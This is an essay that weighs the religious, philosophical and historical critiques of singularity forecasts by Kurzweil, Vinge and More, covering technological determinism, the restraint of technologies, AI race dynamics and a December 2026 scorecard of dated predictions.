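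The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, described a universe that develops from matter to life to mind and ends in an "Omega Point", a union of all minds with God. He is linked to transhumanism through Julian Huxley, a friend who wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. In the 1990s the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the term "Omega Point" for a computation at the end of the universe that would resurrect everyone. Kurzweil's six epochs follow a similar order to Teilhard's stages, but the philosopher John Gray, who reviewed Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books in 2011, saw no sign in Kurzweil's work that he knew of Teilhard.

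In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Blumenberg had already objected to this kind of history. He argued that religious prophecy describes an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas a belief in progress extends something already happening into the future. By this test, Kurzweil's price curves and More's surge are both about progress. The singularity as a horizon nobody can see past looks more like prophecy, although human engineers still cause the event.

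### Comparing Kurzweil and More with apocalyptic writing

According to Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected people to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. He finds all three features in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men complain that our brains learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, which Moravec calls a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". They expect people to enter a future virtual world by copying their minds into machines. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same promises in current talk about AI.

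Other critics add a fixed date and an elect, the chosen few who are saved. Here is how Kurzweil and More compare on these points:

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing | Kurzweil | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Soon, usually with no year given | 2045 | In stages, probably before 2100 |
| Salvation | God defeats evil and founds a new kingdom | Technology overcomes biological limits, but also makes people more destructive | Possible with hard work, wisdom and luck |
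| Immortality | The saved live for ever in glorified bodies | People live as long as they want, partly as software, which may not last for ever | People stop ageing |
| Elect | God saves the righteous | No moral test, but you have to survive until the technology arrives | No moral test, and people change at different times |
| Cause | God's plan | Evolution and technology, which nobody can stop | Human effort, which may fail |

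Kurzweil fits the pattern much better than More does, but the idea of an elect fits even Kurzweil poorly. He and the physician Terry Grossman have written health guides meant to help readers "live long enough to live forever". Success would depend on health, money and luck rather than virtue. Hughes nevertheless thinks most believers in the singularity expect to be among the lucky ones.

The features are also too general to show whether a forecast is a religious fantasy, since they fit a successful vaccination campaign. In the 1960s the World Health Organization set out to rid the world of smallpox within about ten years. Its campaign had a deadline, a great evil to defeat, a better world to come and a treatment that changed people's bodies. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

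Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence of religious influence. In Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, natural and manufactured objects can both be sacred. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built in honour of the emperor. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though he doubts we can be sure they will ever be conscious. Geraci concludes that people with different religious backgrounds tell different stories about the same machines. This is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Western writers disagree among themselves. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains while keeping their bodies.

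Geraci thinks the forecasts' religious appeal affects public debate and research funding whether or not they are accurate, and he does not claim that they are false. Some religious scholars think the resemblance to religion is superficial. Geraci and Robinson cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who finds the posthuman future at odds with most of what Christianity promises. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. About a third still described themselves as religious or spiritual, and Mormon transhumanists welcome the parallels with religion.

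### Kurzweil on purpose and destiny

Critics find their best evidence in Kurzweil's own words. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003), an interviewer asked him whether the growth of intelligence was an end in itself. He compared this to asking about the purpose of life, then said that we will fill the matter and energy around us with intelligence and that "you could say that's an end in itself". In his 2005 book, he called the awakening of the universe "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". In a conversation with Bill Gates in the same book, he said that "we need a new religion", because the old ones mainly served to make death acceptable, and that he wanted the new one to have no charismatic leader.

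In The New York Review of Books, Gray objects to three steps in this reasoning. Kurzweil gives evolution a purpose, though Darwin's theory doesn't require one. He then treats the increase of "order" as progress, which is a value judgement. Finally, he says the purpose of human life is to promote this progress. Kurzweil defines order as "information that fits a purpose", so the argument is circular if the purpose is itself to increase order.

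Gray also asks why anyone should want the result. Love and courage require people who are separate from one another, so they might not exist in a shared cosmic mind. He is also not persuaded that a computer file of everything in a person's brain would be that person. These are strong objections to Kurzweil's philosophy, but they hardly affect his forecasts. The price of computing would have fallen along the same curve if the 2005 book had never mentioned God or destiny. Without those passages, the book would lose Kurzweil's reason for welcoming the outcome and some of his reason for thinking that nobody can prevent it.

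### Does a resemblance to religion count against a claim?

Gray concedes that the religious affinities of Kurzweil's arguments "do not invalidate" them. The big bang theory had similar affinities. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of the biblical creation. The resemblance was real, but it did not show whether they were true. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most of their colleagues came to accept the big bang.

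A religious motive can still make a forecaster's opinion less informative. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that medicine will stop ageing in this century, and an expert tells you that it will. If she would say so in 90% of the cases where it is true and only 10% of the cases where it is false, your estimate should rise to 90%. If fear of death would make her say so in 60% of the cases where it is false, your estimate should rise only to 60%. Her motive matters less when you judge her data and arguments, because people who don't share her fear can check them.

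Kurzweil replied to More in 2002 that the human longing for salvation may not be irrational. "Perhaps we have this inclination precisely to anticipate the Singularity," he said, and religions may have hijacked the real event. This is a poor reply, because natural selection favours traits that helped our ancestors to survive and have children, and it cannot prepare a species for an event thousands of years ahead. The suggestion works only if evolution has a purpose, which is the assumption Gray criticises. A simpler explanation is that people have always feared death, and both religion and medicine respond to this fear.

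Kurzweil gave a better answer at the Singularity Summit in 2008. A short report on the event, *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), quotes him as saying that the idea "did not start from religion" but came from more than thirty years of research on technology trends. He admitted that it achieves some things religions have sought, such as a way to forestall death. His computing data support this account of where the forecasts came from, but they cannot explain the claims about the purpose of the universe, because no trend in technology could show such a purpose.

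By his own account, More was interested in psychic phenomena as a teenager, but he gave up both these and traditional religion as he learned more science. No longer expecting transcendence from either, he decided that people could overcome their limits only through science and technology "steered by human values". A critic can fairly say that transhumanism took the place of religion in his life, but he had changed his standards of evidence first, and he adopted a goal that people might fail to reach.

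Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, because technology could go badly wrong on the way to the singularity. His programme of diet, exercise and supplements shows that he isn't passive. But he considers technological progress unstoppable, which leaves believers little reason to try to influence whether the singularity happens. More's warning therefore applies even to energetic people if they believe nobody can stop the process.

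### Does belief in the singularity rest on faith?

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, ask what justifies belief in the singularity, wherever that belief came from. They consider weighty claims about unseen things, such as a religious prophecy or the claim that the singularity will come within a century. A rationalist accepts such a claim only if there is a proof or a good argument for it, an empiricist only after perceiving the thing itself, and a *fideist* without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, because nobody has perceived one and they reject the arguments for it. They add that the observable facts count against a singularity, because a bright toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use human language.

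That last point is out of date. AI systems now hold long conversations in many languages and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. This does not show that a singularity will follow, but anyone who in 2011 counted AI's poor language skills as evidence against one should now count the improvement in those skills as some evidence for it.

The label "fideist" is also doubtful. A commenter in the forum thread *Charlie Stross* notices that the Bringsjords promise to debunk the arguments for the singularity, and wonders whether they know what the word means. If there are arguments to debunk, at least some believers rely on arguments, and someone who relies on a bad argument is mistaken but isn't a fideist.

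The three categories also leave little room for ordinary forecasts, which rely on trends and probabilities. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000. Nobody could prove or perceive this, but it was a reasonable belief and turned out to be close. Vinge made a similar point in his reply to the Bringsjords, writing that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics and that people planning for the future should compare scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some entrepreneurs were slightly fideistic, since without them we would lose or postpone many inventions.

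The charge fits some believers. The evidence on self-improving machines is compatible with both runaway improvement and a slowdown, so anyone who is certain of a date is claiming more than the evidence supports. So are people who treat rapid growth as confirmation and slow growth as a pause before runaway improvement begins, because nothing could change their minds.

### Perfect societies and who runs them

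Secular promises can also be unrealistic. In *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), the historian Howard Segal studied 25 Americans who published visions of a perfect technological society between 1883 and 1933. They expected machines to bring abundance, clean and orderly cities, and an end to social conflict, often within a century. Segal mainly criticizes them for equating progress with technological progress and treating political problems as technical ones.

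The best known of them, Edward Bellamy, set his novel *Looking Backward* (1888) in the Boston of the year 2000. People there listen to live music over the telephone, pay with a kind of credit card and retire at 45. The state gives everyone an equal income. Broadcast music and credit cards arrived well before 2000, but equal incomes and retirement at 45 did not. Bellamy considered how wealth would be distributed but said very little about power. In his story, the great companies merge peacefully into a single national company because everybody can see that it is time. Workers in the national "industrial army" can't vote for its leaders until they retire.

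Kurzweil and other optimists often answer worries about who will get new technology by arguing that technology gets cheaper. That is true of computers, but a low cost of production does not guarantee a low price. In 2013 the drug company Gilead launched a cure for hepatitis C in the United States at $84,000 a course, and researchers later estimated that a course cost less than $150 to make. The owner of a treatment for ageing could charge far more than it costs to produce, unless competition or governments prevented it.

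Thomas argues that transhumanists neglect this kind of problem because they see technology as a neutral tool and pay too little attention to the capitalist economy that produces it. He also criticises their emphasis on individual choice, which makes each person responsible for the results of a choice that may not have been very free. This is a fair criticism of the movement's libertarian wing. As Thomas acknowledges, it applies much less to transhumanists like Hughes, who want governments to regulate enhancements for safety and provide them to everyone. A sudden singularity would be harder for both wings to deal with, because it would leave little time to pass laws or share out the benefits.

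### The TESCREAL debate

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres combined the religious and political criticisms. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism
- Extropianism, More's early version of transhumanism
- Singularitarianism
- Cosmism, in a modern form that looks forward to merging with machines and spreading through space
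- Rationalism, an internet-based movement to improve human reasoning
- Effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funding and a vision of utopia that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task). They trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics, through people such as Julian Huxley. They also argue that developers should build systems for specific tasks, because engineers can't test a system properly if nobody has defined what it is for.

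James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected to the acronym in 2023, when it was new. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and argued that it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. Hughes was defending his own movement, but he has a point. Some people in these movements want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, while others want to ban it, so evidence against one position may support another. The history of eugenics is a good reason to watch for coercion and contempt for disabled people, but it doesn't show that a voluntary treatment for ageing would be wrong. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they point to the overlap in people and money, and their argument about testing would hold even if the developers had no connection to transhumanism.

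Torres returned to the subject in October 2026, just after Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a term taken from the small program that starts up a computer. Many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) also discusses *AI 2040*, a proposal for a future in which people willingly hand power to trustworthy machines. Torres objects that a tiny group is deciding for everyone, and doubts that most people would convert to "the TESCREAL religion" if they understood its promises. Torres writes that of the about 8.3 billion people on Earth, about 8.3 billion do not want machines to take over. The figure is rhetorical, since it does not count Musk or anyone who agrees with him. But the objection that people should have a say in the decision does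 not depend on the exact number, or on whether the idea is a religion.

Torres once held a very different view of transhumanism. In *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) rejected the movement's belief in progress but tentatively endorsed its programme. Torres argued that much technology solves problems that earlier technology caused. Filters that remove industrial pollution from drinking water, for example, only give us back the clean water our ancestors had. Torres also argued that the number of ways civilization could end had risen from about one to about 23 since the Second World War, by Bostrom's count, and that people before farming had lived relatively healthy lives.

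These arguments weaken the idea that technology always makes life better, but some weaken it more than others. The count of dangers is partly a result of researchers starting to look for them. Roughly half of all children in hunter-gatherer societies died before adulthood. Earlier technology did not cause those deaths, and modern medicine has prevented most such deaths in rich countries.

In 2009, Torres supported transhumanism because the alternatives seemed worse. Torres thought giving up a whole field of new technology was "entirely implausible", so the best course was to develop it carefully. In 2026, Torres thinks the public does not want the future these movements offer and should not have to accept it. Whether people can refuse it depends on how much a society can choose which technologies it develops.

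## Does invention have a direction of its own?

Torres wants the public to be able to refuse a future run by machines, but Vernor Vinge thought nobody could. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets it first. Even if all the world's governments understood the danger and feared it, the work would continue. He expected competition to defeat safety rules too, because any rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it less capable than an unrestricted one.

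Kurzweil also thinks nobody can stop the process, but for a different reason. In his six epochs, evolution moves towards ever greater intelligence. This is a *teleological* explanation, which means it explains a process by its goal. Vinge assumes no such goal, only rivals who each look after their own interests. Both men come close to *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

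Vinge's argument gets stronger as more people become able to build the machine. Suppose ten countries could build it, and each has a 95% chance of holding back in any given decade. The chance that all ten hold back is 60% over one decade and 8% over five. If only two countries could build it, the figures would be 90% and 60%. A treaty with inspections could improve the odds, because each country would then hold back as long as the others did.

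Vinge thought people had some power over the process. They start it, much as a small push sets off an avalanche, and he thought they could choose some of the starting conditions. But he admitted that nobody may know which push is the right one.

### Heilbroner's fixed order

The classic statement of determinism is the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). It begins with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner found in this remark the claims that technology develops in a fixed order and that each stage shapes the society around it.

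Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for a fixed order of invention. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead; for example, nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can say roughly what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He knew of no systematic studies and did not regard the evidence as proof.

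He also explained why an order should exist. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times, but it remained a toy. A useful engine required a better understanding of steam, other industries able to supply the parts, and large iron cylinders accurate enough for a piston to fit. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

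This is a good argument that some inventions have to come before others, but it does not show that the later ones must come at all. Heilbroner's evidence also fits badly with a singularity, because he found a "fairly smooth and continuous profile" in the history of production. Anyone who cites that record to show that technology has a direction should also expect technology to keep developing without a sudden break.

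Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effect on society. Steam-powered factories needed workers who arrived at fixed hours and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Societies also affect which inventions spread. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, but succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive.

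Heilbroner argued for a "soft determinism", which he limited to a period when market forces drive technology and public control is still weak. In a later essay, which *No True Scotland* quotes, he wrote that an "economic force field" makes the path of technology easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If he is right, technology's direction comes from markets as well as machines, and a society could change that direction by changing its markets.

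The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of determinism in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994):

- In the *normative* sense, people let efficiency and productivity outweigh their other values, so technology seems to escape their control.
- In the *nomological* sense, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix what comes next, whatever people want.
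- In the sense of *unintended consequences*, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw or can control.

Bimber thought only the nomological sense should be called technological determinism. In the normative sense, people's values are the cause, and unintended consequences show that events are hard to predict, not that they had to happen. A review with the same title as the book, *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports his conclusion that a theory of history strict enough to count as nomological would be implausible. Vinge's argument fits the normative sense best, because it depends on how much rivals value being ahead.

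### Would someone else have invented it?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that such inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on individual genius.

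The writer Kevin Kelly builds on this evidence in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He points to the more than 20 people who made electric light bulbs before Edison, and argues that inventions arrive in much the same order wherever technology develops. He thinks only the general form of an invention, such as the telephone, is inevitable, and not a specific version like the iPhone.

A list of duplicated inventions can't show how many possible inventions nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated the problem in 1963 by imagining a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The table gives the expected results for a thousand men and for three thousand.

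| Men reaching | Apples nobody touches | Apples one man touches | Apples two or more men touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 264 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 149 | 801 |

When a thousand men reach for apples, 42% of the apples that anyone finds are found by two or more men. Someone who saw only those apples might think the men were bound to find everything, although they missed more than a third of the apples on the tree. Duplicate inventions are therefore good evidence that those particular inventions were likely, but much weaker evidence that technology as a whole could develop in only one way.

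The argument is strongest for goals that many people pursue at once. If 20 teams work independently on a problem and each has a 20% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. Many companies are now trying to build superhuman AI, so if current methods can produce it, the failure of any one company would make little difference. But if all the teams rely on the same idea and it doesn't work, they will all fail.

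Bell and Gray also lived in the same country and drew on the same science. Societies that had no contact with each other offer a better test. People in the Americas independently developed farming, cities and writing, which supports Kelly's view. But ancient Mexicans put wheels on small figurines and not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. *No True Scotland* gives the example of Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. The essay also warns against defining a civilisation by its technologies, because the claim that all civilisations develop those technologies would then be circular.

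### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, call it a "retrospective distortion" to see the history of the bicycle as steady progress towards the modern design. In the 1880s the high-wheeled penny-farthing competed with many alternatives, including safer versions such as the Xtraordinary and the Facile. Some of these sold, although later histories treated them as curiosities. Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks like an ancestor of today's bicycle, failed commercially.

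Different groups wanted different things from a bicycle. Young men enjoyed the speed and danger of the high-wheeler, while many others wanted a machine they would not fall off. Convention kept women off high-wheelers, and opponents of cycling threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels. Pinch and Bijker argue that something about a design is a problem only when some group regards it as one.

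Their best example is the air-filled tyre, which John Dunlop introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly. Then riders with air tyres began to win races so easily that serious competitors soon used nothing else. The tyre succeeded as a way to go faster, which was not Dunlop's purpose. According to lecture notes in UMSL's *The Social Construction*, people took the modern design for granted after 1898.

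Historians of cycling have disputed the details of Bijker's account. Nick Clayton, who edited a magazine on old bicycles, criticised its "many serious historical inaccuracies" at a meeting of the International Cycling History Conference, according to the conference's proceedings.

Mechanics also limited the possible outcomes more than this account suggests. On a penny-farthing the pedals turn the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moves the rider forward by the circumference of the wheel, about 4.8 metres for a 60-inch wheel. A 30-inch wheel covers only 2.4 metres, but a chain that turns it twice for each turn of the pedals brings the distance back to 4.8. Once strong chains were cheap, a low bicycle could go as fast as a high one with much less danger, so the penny-farthing was unlikely to win in the end.

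Rules still decided part of the bicycle's design. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, a bicycle on which the rider leans back with the pedals in front. The following year the international cycling union excluded recumbents from ordinary races, so most manufacturers had little reason to develop them. That ruling helps to explain why we sit upright on bicycles, even though mechanics helps to explain why they are low and driven by chains.

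Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, say the central idea of this approach is that a design could always have been different. They think it concentrates too much on what groups do and neglects the social structures that make some groups more powerful than others. In the 1880s, for example, women who wanted a safer bicycle had less power over its design than the men who owned the factories.

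### Camels, horses and old machines

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla looked for a pattern that covers all of technology. He compared inventions to living species, which become more diverse without moving towards any goal. As an example, he cited Marx's surprise that Birmingham workshops made 500 kinds of hammer. According to the publisher, the book explains which inventions societies adopt "without invoking either biological necessity or technological progress".

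The camel is a better test because it replaced the wheeled cart, and many people regard the wheel as essential. Between about 300 and 700 CE, people in much of the Middle East gave up carts and carried their goods on camels. Camels need no roads or bridges, and one driver can lead several. No Tech Magazine quotes Basalla's view that the belief that the wheel is a universal need "is of recent origin".

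This is strong evidence against a universal ranking in which carts always come after pack animals. But the traders were still looking for the cheapest way to move goods, and lorries later replaced most of the camels. Basalla accepted that people can make progress towards a narrow goal, such as lower transport costs. Lowering the price of computation is also a narrow goal, so Kurzweil's best evidence is consistent with Basalla's argument. But the argument does undermine the idea that hammers, camels and computers are all part of one advance.

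*The Evolution of Technology*, a reader's review of Basalla's book, stresses another of his arguments, that technology can seem to advance through sudden revolutions by individual geniuses because historians leave out the many small steps in between. Someone looking back on Max More's surge might likewise mistake it for a break.

David Edgerton, a British historian, thinks most histories of technology give too much weight to first inventions and too little to what people actually use. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he describes several old technologies that remained important or even grew long after newer ones appeared:

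- **Horses.** People remember the German army of the Second World War for its tanks, but it still had about 1.2 million horses in early 1945.
- **Bicycles.** Around 2000, the world made about 100 million bicycles a year and only about 40 million cars.
- **Steam.** The standard story links steam power with the years around 1800, but Britain used far more of it a century later. Economic historians estimate about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and nearly 10 million in 1907.

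These figures show another weakness of Kurzweil's milestones. His chart dates a technology by its first appearance, so it places the steam engine in the eighteenth century, when steam had hardly begun to change most people's lives. If he dated each technology by the year people used it most, the order would change and some of the gaps would disappear. Coal would have no date yet, because the world burned more of it in 2024 than in any earlier year.

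Edgerton's evidence bears more on how technologies are used than on how they are invented. Armies did eventually give up horses, and cars spread even though people kept using bicycles. A new technology can also change history before it becomes common, as two atomic bombs did in 1945.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. He summarised the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

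1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We cannot use scientific methods to predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that forecasts our future as astronomers forecast eclipses.

The second step needs the most support. If a scientist works out today what she will discover next year, she has already made the discovery, so it can no longer be next year's. Popper argued that the same applies to a calculating machine and to a whole society of scientists. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To say what the invention will be, he has to describe a wheel, which means he has already invented it.

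The argument rules out predictions of what people will discover, but not of how fast they will discover it. We can be confident that someone will calculate another trillion digits of pi, although nobody knows yet what those digits are. Similarly, Kurzweil could forecast the price of computation without knowing how future chips would work. Popper himself allowed predictions, such as those economists make, of what will happen under stated conditions.

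The conclusion in step 3 is also too broad, because new knowledge affects some parts of history much more than others. The United Nations, for example, used figures for births and deaths to predict quite accurately what the world's population would be in 2000. But a machine-driven singularity would depend almost entirely on new knowledge, so Popper's argument counts against a detailed account of how it will happen.

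Popper's argument counts equally against people who are sure that the singularity will not happen. Someone who claims that no future discovery will make research much faster also needs to know what people will discover. The argument also makes the singularity less unusual as a limit to prediction, since people have never been able to predict what comes after the next important discovery.

### Can people stop a technology?

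Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, makes a recent version of the determinist case in *The future of AI is already written*. It compares humanity to a "roaring stream" flowing down to a valley, and says barriers can delay the water but not stop it. It acknowledges that the world has prevented human cloning and that the United States almost gave up nuclear power, but doesn't think these cases show that people have much control. The company benefits if customers and governments believe that automation is inevitable, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

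The history of restraint is mixed:

| Technology | What happened | What made restraint easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | The United States stopped paying for its own in 1971 and banned supersonic civil flights over land in 1973; only 14 Concordes entered airline service | Easier: slower jets make the same journeys much more cheaply |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | A 1987 treaty led to cuts of about 99% | Easier: manufacturers found substitutes |
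| Human cloning | Many countries banned it, and nobody has confirmed a birth | Easier: it offers little military or economic advantage |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme | Harder: laboratories are easy to hide, and the treaty has no inspectors |
| Nuclear weapons | President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s; nine have them today | Harder: they bring great power. Easier: making the material takes large plants |

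Supersonic flight shows that a technology can work, have powerful supporters and still fail for decades. Governments can also reverse a restriction, as when President Trump ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land. The Soviet programme is the best evidence for Vinge's view, because a government used a ban to get ahead of rivals who obeyed it. Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case, because governments have slowed their spread without stopping it.

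Nothing else offers the same advantage as superhuman AI, so on that count it would be one of the hardest technologies to restrain. The hardware makes restraint easier, because training the largest models takes huge data centres and advanced chips that very few factories can make. But limits on hardware become less effective as software improves. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, as it has since GPT-2, a system that needs 10,000 chips today will need about one in ten years. Limits on data centres would then delay the technology but not prevent it permanently.

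A delay can still matter. If safety research needs ten years and dangerous machines are five years away, delaying the machines by another five could decide the outcome. People can also change the order of inventions by speeding some up. In a reply to Mechanize, the Cosmos Institute calls belief in technological inevitability "more akin to faith than law" and wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy. Solar power is a good precedent, because governments paid for panels long before solar could compete with coal, and the growing market helped make them cheap. But this worked because buyers eventually preferred solar for its price. Safer AI would need a similar advantage, or rules that gave it one.

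### Does believing in a race create one?

Fisher and Severini think the debate over AI depends more on people's views of history than on technical facts. They sort the participants into four groups:

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | AI will certainly transform society (Vinge, Kurzweil) | AI will probably transform society (Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Forecasts of the distant future are not worth making (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Such forecasts are possible, but growth will slow down (Modis) |

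Everyone in the table has to answer three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovations will come faster than the obstacles to them. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove the answers. They also suspect that weak believers get some of their confidence from strong ones. Bostrom, for example, relied on surveys of AI experts, but only 31% of those surveyed replied, and those who already took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer.

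The objection to strong believers is sound, since nobody can be certain on all three points. It is weaker against weak believers, who need only a reasonable chance of being right. Evidence can also tell us more about these questions than Fisher and Severini suggest. Economists can measure whether research is getting harder, and Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour will not outperform people looks much weaker now that AI has proved theorems people could not.

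Their most important claim is that believing a technology is inevitable can lead people to build it. If companies and governments expect someone to build superhuman AI, each has a reason to try to be first. An example with two companies shows when this is true. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
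| **Build** | 8 | 3 |

Here the company does best if both hold back, because even a winner would face the dangers of the machine. Building is the better choice only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to build. Two companies with identical interests could therefore either race or hold back, depending only on what each expects the other to do. But if building alone were worth 12 instead of 8, building would be better whatever the rival did. Fisher and Severini are right about the first case and Vinge about the second. Which case is closer to reality depends on how dangerous the leading companies think the machines would be to them.

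The atomic bomb shows how belief can drive invention. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible and drawing attention to German activity. The United States eventually built the bomb to beat Germany to it, but Germany never made a sustained effort. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission less than a year before the letter. But the work continued even after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason in 1944, while almost all his colleagues stayed.

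The article also quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that influential people's belief in technological determinism "has real consequences". The belief is not the only cause of the race in AI, since companies would compete for customers even if nobody had heard of the singularity. But they might move more slowly if they did not think that the first to succeed would win everything.

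### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They consider AI important, and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products, learn to use them, and change their organisations and laws. These reasons overlap with the brakes More describes.

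By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if people got a quarter more done in those hours, total output per hour would rise by less than 1%. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital.

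The blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied that AI has already spread abnormally. Many people, including doctors and lawyers, started using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. This is a good reply for individuals, but it is weaker for hospitals and courts, which remain responsible for the results and can forbid tools they don't trust.

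A more serious difficulty, which also applies to most of More's brakes, is that slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence is not the same as power. They expect people to keep deciding what machines may do, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising the machines. This is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, because people would have to keep refusing to hand over control even when handing it over would be profitable.

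Slow adoption also does not show that a technology lacks direction. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but it eventually did so in almost every industrial country. The delay gave people time to choose how they would live with it. They set safety standards, decided who would own the power stations and extended supply to farms that private companies had ignored. If AI spreads at a similar pace, most of the similar choices about it are still ahead. If it can soon act effectively without anyone having to adopt it, people will have to make the important choices before it leaves the laboratory.

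## How have the dated forecasts turned out?

How long people have to make those choices depends on when such machines arrive. Adams and von Foerster got their dates, 2025 and 2026, by extending a curve, and both dates have passed. Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and More predicted events instead, and enough time has gone by to check some of their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Position in December 2026 |
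|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open, and close to schedule |
| Kurzweil, 2013 | Devices in the bloodstream link brains to the cloud | 2030s | Open, but nothing like it exists |
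| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| More, 2002 | People become posthuman in stages | 2020 to 2100, probably around mid-century | Open |
| More, 2002 | Very long lives before superintelligence | "Fairly likely", no date | Looks wrong |

Good's forecast is the only one that has clearly failed. He gave it as a probability, and events given a 60% chance should fail to happen about 40% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. But he missed by a lot. He allowed 35 years for a machine that surpasses every person in every intellectual activity, and 26 years after his deadline there still isn't one.

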